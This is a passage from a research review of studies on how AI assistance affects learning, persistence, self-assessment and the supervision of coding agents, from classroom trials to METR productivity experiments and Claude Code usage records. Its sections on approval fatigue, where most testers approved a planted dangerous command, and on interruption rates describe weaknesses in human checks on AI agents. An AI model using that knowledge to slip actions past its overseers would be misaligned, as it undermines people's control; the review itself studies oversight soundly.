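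*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 American adults, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. About half of the participants could consult GPT-5, which the researchers had given the solution to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. After roughly ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, but their pay did not depend on their answers and a wrong answer carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

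The table shows the results for those last three problems, after the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or could not do basic problems.

| Experiment | People | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

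Experiment 1 probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by asking the AI. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In Experiment 2, the researchers screened people with a test taken before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping could have been due to chance. So the evidence that people perform worse unassisted is stronger than the evidence that they persist less, which comes mainly from the small reading experiment.

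How people used the assistant seemed to affect how well they did later. In Experiment 2, 61% of those who had it said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

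These people had not necessarily lost any skill. The control group had just practised 11 fraction problems, while anyone who asked for answers had practised far fewer. Some people may also have given up out of annoyance at losing a useful tool. In the last two experiments, the researchers tried to allow for this by taking a help panel away from the control group too, but that panel had held only old solutions or general tips. They tested everyone immediately, so we don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Students working for a grade would also have more reason to persist than these adults, who were paid a flat fee.

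### When does AI help students learn?

In a trial at Middlebury College in the United States, access to AI improved how well students later performed without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use AI and provided them with a ChatGPT account. All the students then took a test without AI, and returned about a week later for another test and essay, again without AI.

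Students without AI got 56.3% of the first test right, and those allowed to use it scored 6.7 points higher. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and their essays were clearer and more relevant to the question. About a third of the students who could use AI did not, so the gain for those who did was probably larger, around 10 points on the first test. That test had only five questions. Students in the AI group also broke its rules more often, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that the rule-breaking explains at most a modest part of the gain.

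The difference in tasks may explain why these results differ from those in Turkey. The Middlebury students were learning about an unfamiliar subject, and they most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts. It also did some of their writing, so they spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. The Turkish students were practising methods their teachers had already explained, so when they copied an answer, they skipped the practice that the session was meant to give them.

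Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a median student up about seven places in a class of 100. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the student, and gains from designs where it coached the student. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found no overall effect in two laboratory experiments, but did find evidence that the result depended on how students used the model.

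The same was true within the Middlebury trial. About half of the AI users worked with ChatGPT, mostly by asking for explanations, and their higher test scores lasted. About a third had it do the work for them, and their essays were better while they had AI but no better a week later. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, students chose how to use ChatGPT, so part of the difference may come from the kind of student who asks for explanations.

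OpenAI tried to encourage the more useful habits by default with study mode, a version of ChatGPT that guides students through a problem and checks their understanding. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some used one of two versions of study mode, in sessions of about 40 minutes. The others used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off.

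In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than those without AI. In neuroscience they did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance, and technical problems had cut into their study time. These are early results from an analysis OpenAI had not finished. Nobody in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so the gain could have come from simply having a chatbot rather than from the way study mode teaches.

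Bastani and colleagues compared two designs directly. Students who used the guided tutor scored 3 to 5 points higher in the exam than those who used the open chatbot, depending on the analysis. However, the guided tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, and the researchers did not test these features separately, though their evidence of copying suggests that withholding answers mattered more. The guided tutor only prevented a loss, since its students did no better in the exam than students with books.

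Withholding answers may matter less when people get feedback on how they use them. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI suggested replies during live chats. When the AI went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their productivity gains. Tsipursky hypothesizes that they learned because they saw how customers reacted to each reply, whereas a student who copies a solution may learn nothing from it. No study has compared the two situations directly.

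### What did students think they had learned?

After each exam, the Turkish students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. The open-chatbot group gave about the same ratings as the group with books, although it had done worse. The guided-tutor group thought it had done better than the group with books, although it had not. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were too optimistic about what the AI had done for them.

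The evidence of overconfidence is stronger for the guided tutor than for the open chatbot. Students with higher earlier grades did better in the exam and also rated themselves higher. If self-ratings followed scores as closely in the chatbot group, its 5.4-point drop in scores should have lowered its ratings by about 0.10 on the researchers' statistical scale. Its ratings fell by 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.15, so the students may have noticed the whole decline or none of it. The guided-tutor group's ratings rose by 0.13, with a margin of error of 0.11, while its scores hardly changed, so a tutor that protects students' learning may still leave them overconfident.

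Students at Middlebury did not notice an improvement from using AI. Before the first test, they rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. During the session, the average rating rose from about 1.6 to 4.8 in the group without AI. It rose almost exactly as much in the group with AI, which then did better on the test. Students may be poor at sensing a difference of five or six points in test scores, in either direction. If so, their calibration about themselves would worsen whenever an assistant modestly changed their ability, even for the better.

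Contractor and Reyes also asked students who had used AI in the experiment to estimate how much it had changed their test scores, and asked the other students how much it would have changed theirs. On average, the first group's estimates were close to the measured effect, and the second group's were too high. This is some of the most direct evidence that experience improves people's judgement of what AI does for them. But an average can be accurate while most individual guesses are wrong, and the students had only one session. More than 80% of students at the college already used AI, so the overestimates did not come from people who had never tried it.

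Longer use does not guarantee accurate self-assessment. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* compares two sections of an economics course over a semester. The 29 students encouraged to use AI became more engaged and confident than the 28 barred from it, but did no better in the exams. Because there were only two small classes, something other than AI may have caused the difference in confidence. The extra confidence may also have been justified, since students can start out underrating themselves.

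Liu and colleagues suggest that people who rarely work alone become worse at judging their own abilities, and that this makes them less persistent. That would explain the skipped problems, but the researchers did not ask participants how well they expected to do.

### Could students spot the errors?

These trials had different aims, and a good result on one measure is weak evidence about the others. The table lists each trial's reported results.

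| Trial | Unassisted performance | Persistence | Self-assessment | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school | Exam straight after practice | No | Ratings after each exam | Indirect estimate |
| Fractions and reading | Three problems straight after AI use | Problems skipped | No | No |
| Middlebury | Tests on the day and a week later | No | Rated knowledge, estimated effect of AI | No |
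| Study mode | Exams in two subjects | No | No | No |
| Bocconi | No | No | No | No |

Only the Turkish trial provides much evidence on reliance on wrong answers. Bastani and colleagues estimated how practice scores varied with the open chatbot's error rate on each problem. Their model implies that students with the chatbot would score about 36 points higher than those with books on problems it always got right, and about 9 points lower on problems where it always used a wrong method. The second figure is rough, but it suggests that some students accepted wrong answers to problems they could have solved themselves, which counts as over-reliance on any of the usual scores.

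Arithmetic slips lowered students' scores about as much as wrong methods did. The researchers had expected students to catch more of the slips, since the students knew arithmetic fairly well. The researchers conclude that students either couldn't spot the errors or didn't make the effort to check. Many probably never read the working. Understanding mathematics better would not have helped those students, because they were not using what they already knew.

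The estimate combines all four sessions, so it can't show whether students caught more errors in the last session than in the first. A separate estimate for each session would come closer to measuring a change in discrimination than anything in the other trials. Puppart and Aru, described earlier, measured how often high-school students in Tartu accepted wrong answers, but only in one sitting.

Because the guided tutor had the correct solutions, it rarely made mistakes, and its students were unlikely to learn something false from it. But they also had almost no errors to catch. A student could spend a year with such a tutor, correctly learn to trust it, and then extend the same trust to an ordinary chatbot that makes many more mistakes. None of these trials tested what happens when students switch.

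The guided tutor's effect on study habits is also uncertain. By the fourth session, its students most often opened a conversation by offering their own answer, which hardly anyone did with the open chatbot. But the tutor was instructed to withhold help until students had shown their work, so they had little choice. They might go back to asking for answers as soon as a chatbot would provide them.

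A tutor that asks for an attempt before it helps also gives researchers a record of the student's first answer, which RAIR and RSR require and ordinary chat lacks. If the tutor also made occasional errors that the researchers knew about, they could track how students handled correct and incorrect advice over a school year. They would have to weigh the value of this data against the harm of teaching children something false, and correct each error soon afterwards.

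People who get good results with an AI may still not notice when it fails. Tsipursky cites an experiment in which 758 knowledge workers did tasks, most of which suited the AI. On those tasks, people with the AI worked faster and produced better answers than people without it. But on one problem, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the AI, people with the AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer.

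### The Estonian study

The largest study of students and AI is under way in Estonia, where a national programme called AI Leap began in 2025. According to Apolitical, a platform for public servants, it combines a learning app for students, training for teachers, and research into whether they work. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the app. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes it as a Socratic tutor, which prompts students with questions instead of simply giving them answers.

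OpenAI is running a study with the University of Tartu and Stanford University to test its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a set of tools for tracking how students learn with AI over time. The study covers nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. OpenAI's announcement mentions a randomised trial but does not describe the groups. Its list of outcomes to measure includes persistence, recall, motivation, engagement and students' monitoring of their own learning, but not their ability to spot the assistant's errors.

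No results on learning appear to have come out by early December 2026. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education*, a newsletter from the start of the school year, says the Tartu researchers presented their study at a meeting in San Francisco, but gives no findings. It calls the broader research on AI and learning "early and mixed".

The information available so far is about who uses AI. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that 95% of nearly 800 teachers surveyed in the programme had used AI in their work. It also cites a survey from early 2024, before the programme began, in which 90% of upper-secondary students had used AI to study. A group of students without the app would therefore still include AI users. Comparing them with students who have the app would show what the app adds to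 the chatbots students already use, but not the overall effect of AI.

Uptake has also been uneven. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) describes 33 interviews with students and teachers at five schools between February and April. The interviewer was most surprised by how much the schools differed. At some, people did not know how to create an account. If many students barely open the app, an average over all 20,000 will understate its effect, good or bad, on those who use it. Comparing heavy users with light users would not solve this, because the heavy users may have been keener students to begin with.

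There may also be little time for a clean comparison. Plans described on e-Estonia, a site about the country's digital services, would extend the programme in September 2026 to vocational schools and a new year of high-school students, leaving fewer students without the app for comparison. The first students to complete the programme will leave school in spring 2027.

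## What has been found among programmers?

Programmers' work produces evidence of their mistakes, which is useful because few jobs have exams. A programmer who accepts faulty code from an assistant may see an error message within seconds. Later, a test may fail, a colleague may reverse the change, or a customer may report a bug. Researchers can use these events as partial ground truth about ordinary work, without planting errors or paying an expert to mark every answer.

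Programmers were also the first large group of workers to use AI agents, which can edit files and run commands as well as answer questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the company's programming interface.

### Where the ground truth runs out

A test checks only the cases its author thought of. For example, an assistant writing code to split a restaurant bill may overlook bills that don't divide evenly. If it also writes the tests, they may leave out those bills too, and the faulty code will pass. A reversed change doesn't always indicate a mistake, because a team may remove correct code that it no longer wants. Bug reports depend on someone running into the bug, so widely used software can seem to have more mistakes than rarely used software.

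Security flaws are harder to count. Code with a security hole can work normally for years, until an attacker sends it an input that no ordinary user would. Until then, the programmer who accepted the code gets the same feedback as for secure code. She may become well calibrated about whether the assistant's code runs but badly calibrated about whether it is safe.

Programmers may never get a clear answer about whether code is maintainable, meaning easy for people to understand and change later. Poorly organised code works today but adds a few hours to someone's work next year. That person is often not the one who accepted the code, and experienced programmers can disagree about whether it was bad.

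### Learning a new library

Programmers need some skill of their own to catch the errors that tests miss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers acquire this skill when an assistant helps them. The trial, which came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic, had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. The developers had all used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio.

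The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. A random half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write a complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged about 50%, and the others about 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points, not 17.) The 95% interval for the gap, calculated from the reported effect size, runs from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

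The assistant did not clearly save time, but everyone who had it finished the second task, while four of the 26 developers without it did not.

The largest gap was in the debugging questions, which required developers to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to developers without AI running into more errors during the tasks and having to fix them alone. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it matters for calibration because a programmer who can't find errors will struggle to tell whether the assistant's code is correct. The quiz did not test that directly, since nobody had to decide whether to accept an AI's suggestion.

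The developers who used AI also rated their own learning lower than those without it did. The Turkish students with the open chatbot rated themselves about as highly as the students with books, although they had learned less. Professional developers may be better at noticing what they have missed, but their lower ratings do not show that they knew how much they had missed.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers with AI into six styles of use.

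| Style of use | Developers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

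The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. Those who had AI write everything finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked only about concepts.

Shen and Tamkin did not assign the styles at random, so their results don't show that developers can keep the benefits of AI and avoid the harm by asking the right kind of question. Developers who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost, and would have scored badly anyway. Each group also had only two to seven people, so one unusual person could change an average a great deal.

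The trial lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. It shows that people learned less of something new, but it does not show that they lost a skill they already had. Shen and Tamkin suspect, but did not test, that agents would do more harm than a chat assistant because users have to think less about what to ask.

Their early pilots also show how hard it is to keep a comparison group away from AI. In the first, 35% of the developers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, which had stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to make sure people complied.

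### Forecast, remembered and measured speed

Programmers can also misjudge how much an assistant helps them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known test of this and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 real tasks from software projects they already worked on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

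The table shows each group's estimate of how much AI changed the time a task took, alongside the measured change. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the outside experts' forecasts and reports that tasks took about 56% longer than the developers had expected. Combined with the measured slowdown, this implies the developers had forecast a saving of about 24%.

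| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | about 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% interval 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from what the developers believed. After about 15 tasks each, their estimates had moved only four percentage points towards the measured result and were still 39 points away.

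These developers had plenty of feedback about whether their code worked but almost none about AI's effect on their speed. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they could only guess how long a task would have taken without it. The trial therefore measured one kind of self-calibration, and developers could do badly on it while still being good at spotting the assistant's mistakes.

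Developers can also underestimate how much a tool helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* also describes an earlier trial in which freelancers with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster than those without it. The freelancers estimated the gain at about 35%. The measured effects in the two trials differ by about 75 percentage points, but the developers' estimates differ by only 15. People may give a similar, moderately positive answer whatever the tool's actual effect, although two trials with different developers aren't enough to establish that.

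*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, finds the same split across many studies, with the largest gains in self-reports and vendors' figures and the smallest in independent measurements. It compares METR's trial with a study in which Anthropic's staff reported a 50% gain, and attributes the difference in results entirely to the method of measurement because the models were similar. That conclusion is too strong, since the developers and their tasks also differed.

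### How newer models changed the picture

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe what went wrong with it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

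METR (2026) considers both figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made their hours hard to record.

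METR assumes that AI would have helped most with the missing tasks. It bases this largely on the developers' expectations, which its first trial had found badly wrong on average. But people who overestimate the benefit on every task may still know which tasks benefit most. TFD (2026) checked this with METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The estimated speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This suggests that their forecasts were somewhat informative, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's averages.

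After talking to participants, METR still thinks AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research and development at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

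METR has also tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This shows how much more one model helps than the other, but not how either compares with working without AI.

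None of these results shows that developers now judge the benefit more accurately. Suppose a developer has believed since early 2025 that AI saves her 20% of her time. If the true effect went from a 19% loss to an 18% saving, her estimate would now be nearly right even though her judgment hadn't improved.

There is some reason to doubt recent self-reports of how much AI helps. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller gain in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR looked more closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. In the two cases where it could examine their public work, the claims seemed greatly exaggerated.

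### Auto-approval and interruptions

Programmers' use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how they supervise AI over a longer period. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users could instead let it take every action without asking, and interrupt if they saw something they didn't like.

Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool to compare accounts with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops.)

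Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic suggests the extra interruptions may come from people with better instincts for when Claude needs their help.

That is plausible, but the records would look the same if users had become less careful. Suppose three programmers each have 1,000 turns with Claude, 100 of which contain a serious mistake. One programmer is new and approves actions one at a time, and the other two use full auto-approval.

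| | New user | Experienced, more discerning | Experienced, less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Faulty turns interrupted | 20 | 60 | 25 |
| Sound turns interrupted | 30 | 30 | 65 |
| Faulty turns stopped at an approval prompt | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty turns let through | 55 | 40 | 75 |

Anthropic's two measures would be the same for both experienced users, even though only one has learned to recognise trouble. The other interrupts mostly because Claude is slow or because he has changed his mind, and he lets through more mistakes than the beginner. A researcher could tell the two apart only by knowing which turns were faulty.

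In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as users providing missing technical context or corrections, which is the category closest to catching a mistake. It attributed another 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to the user already having enough help. Anthropic did not report how these shares change with experience, so they don't show whether its reading is right. That reading would be more convincing if corrections made up a growing share as users gained experience.

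Some of the rise in interruptions may also result from turning off approval prompts. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Without the prompts, she can only interrupt, so her interruptions may increase even if she steps in less often overall.

The accounts differed in more than experience. The analysis of auto-approval covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Those users may have been unusually keen from the start, while people who distrusted Claude had probably left. Their later sessions also took place after Anthropic had improved the product, so they may have had good reason to check less. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some may simply have taken a while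 to change the default settings.

By contrast, Anthropic's own staff intervened less often between August and December 2025. Their average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions a session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Here Anthropic treats *fewer* interventions as a good sign, which is reasonable because it also measured success, although Claude judged that too. Tracking both measures for individual customers, from their first session to their 750th, would give much better evidence than the rate of interruptions alone.

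### Do people read the approval prompts?

Whether auto-approval weakens supervision depends on how carefully people were checking before. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

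The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had earlier called this problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The decline fits Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which people check less after each period without trouble. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the beginning, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

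In ordinary use, people approve 97% of prompts. If the testers also refused 3% of harmless commands, their *d′* would be about 0.8 and their acceptance threshold *c* about −1.5. That would mean they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent, but accepted nearly everything. This estimate is rough because it combines two different groups.

The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check. Still, because the commands were planted, we know for certain which actions were wrong, and we can't learn that from the usage records. The result supports Anthropic's view that approving every action can be poor supervision, so a user who turns the prompts off may lose little protection. The result does not show that she interrupts at the right moments afterwards,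 because nobody planted a dangerous action in a session without prompts.

Programmers seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They approve nearly every command, but when Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections may reflect a change of preference rather than a mistake in the plan.

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started with the automated check, unless the user had chosen another setting. Researchers can therefore no longer treat a session that runs without manual approval as good evidence that its user decided to trust Claude more.

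### Expertise and success

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to connecting users' behaviour with results. It examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the specific task, not their job or general programming ability. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because she knows which rules a reconciliation script must follow and notices the case it gets wrong.

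Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded. A success counted as "verified" only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the task, or explicit confirmation from the user. The table gives rates adjusted for the task's type, value and subject, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
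| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most purposes. A background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

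This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people can verify an AI's answer only if they know what a good solution looks like. However, the measures of expertise and success overlap. Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A user who asks for tests will therefore look more expert, and passing tests also help to verify her success. Misunderstandings that make a session fail may also make the user look like a novice. The gap in partial success is less affected by the first problem, because partial success requires no firm evidence, but no less affected by the second.

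The study also compares sessions by expertise, not by how long people had used Claude, so it does not show whether months of use make anyone more expert. Shen and Tamkin's results raise the possibility that some users become less expert. If developers learn less about work they hand over, they may not gain the knowledge that would later help them steer the agent. No study has yet followed the same developers long enough to find out.

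Anthropic also did not see what happened to the code after each session. A program that passed its tests counts as a verified success even if it had a security hole or someone later threw it away.

### What developers say about trust

Surveys suggest that developers can use AI more while trusting it less. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that in the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year before. The share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43% to 33% over the same period.

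Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, compared with 31% the year before. The 2026 survey offered a different set of answers, so the increase may not reflect a real rise in trust.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trusts the output when it is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trusts it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
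| Trusts it only for low-risk tasks | 16.3% |
| Does not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trusts it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose an answer that used the word "trust" in a positive sense. A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could have chosen the top answer in 2026 without changing her mind, because that answer only means she believes what she has checked. The rise is therefore weak evidence that developers have become more trusting.

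Stack Overflow (2026) found that the share of respondents using agents at work every day rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. Daily use may make people view AI more favourably, or people who like AI may use it more. Our World in Data cautions that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, so respondents may not be typical of developers.

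The most common answer in 2026 describes a sensible policy of trusting what one can easily verify, but it doesn't show that developers actually verify it. Anthropic's testers could have verified the dangerous command by reading it, but 86% of them approved it.

Developers also report saving less time with AI than they used to. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share who said they saved ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved over that period, so the drop could mean that developers had overestimated their savings and have since become better calibrated. They may equally have got used to AI and forgotten how long the same tasks once took. Atlassian would need measured times for the same developers to tell these explanations apart.

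## What can a lab learn from its own usage records?

A company that runs an AI assistant already has records of what users asked, how the assistant answered and what they did next in the product, so it doesn't have to recruit participants or rely on their memories. If someone has used the assistant for six months, the company could in principle compare her first month with her sixth. But chats rarely include a check on the answer, such as a failed software test, so the records usually show what she did with an answer but not whether it was right.

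### What each record shows

Products differ in what they log. The table lists common records and what each would leave open about the bookkeeper.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copied or accepted answers | She probably used the answer | Whether it was right, and whether she checked it elsewhere |
| Edits | How much she changed before leaving the chat | Whether she fixed an error or only the tone, and what she changed later |
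| Follow-up questions | She wanted to know more | Whether she doubted the answer or was curious |
| Clicks on sources | She opened a source | Whether she read it, and whether she opens sources for the answers that need checking |
| Regenerated answers | She wanted a different answer | Whether the first was wrong or just too long |
| Ratings | What she thought of the answer at the time | Whether she would think the same once she knew the outcome |
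| Return visits | She still has a use for the assistant | Whether her trust in it is justified, and why other people left |

Usage records are better evidence of a change in a user's behaviour than of a change in her calibration. Suppose a user asks 100 questions in January and another 100 in June, and corrects the assistant ten times in January but only five times in June. The same drop could occur because the assistant made fewer errors or because she caught a smaller share of them. If it made 20 errors in January and 10 in June, she caught half of them in both months. If it made 20 errors in both months, the share she caught fell from half to a quarter.

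Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, found friction, meaning anything that slowed users down, in 49.7% of about 250,000 real conversations with Claude. In 8.3% of those conversations, or about 4% of the whole sample, the source was a hallucination, in which Claude had made something up. When users corrected a factual error, the outcome was productive in 76.8% of cases. But an error that nobody notices causes no friction, so the 4% doesn't show how many false statements users accepted.

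### How Anthropic Insights works

Shao and colleagues never saw the conversations themselves. They used results from Anthropic Insights, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced under its original name. Anthropic built it to study usage without having staff read private chats. It works in six steps:

1. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on or whether the assistant pushes back at any point. Some questions have set answers to choose from and others are open-ended.
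2. Claude reads a random sample of conversations and answers the questions about each one, with instructions to leave out private information.
3. The tool counts the multiple-choice answers. It converts the open-ended ones into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups those that are close together.
4. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details. A further check by a model removes any description that still contains them.
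6. The tool sorts the groups into broader categories, and researchers receive the descriptions and counts.

A lab could use this tool to find out whether users challenge Claude more often as they gain experience. Claude would check each conversation for a challenge, and the researchers would compare the percentages for new and old accounts. But they couldn't open the conversations to see whether the users had been right.

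The tool identifies topics well. When Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew, it reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures apply only to questions about topics. Nobody had tested questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions in the same way. Judging whether a user trusted an answer too much is similar to answering those questions, and harder than identifying a topic.

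The appendix also explains how such judgements can go wrong. If researchers ask about every user's attitude to running, Claude will find one even for a user who only wanted book recommendations. If they ask what went wrong in each conversation, it will find faults even in conversations that went well. Claude also tends to exaggerate, so it may describe a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". A lab that asked Claude to describe how each user over-relied would therefore get a report of over-reliance for every user, including those who did not over-rely. Anthropic advises researchers to include an option for "nothing notable", and to use multiple-choice questions when they want to know how common something is.

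### Outside researchers try the tool

In a 2026 Anthropic pilot, three outside groups designed their own studies with the tool. The groups were the Stanford lab of Shao and colleagues, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but otherwise had no say in the findings.

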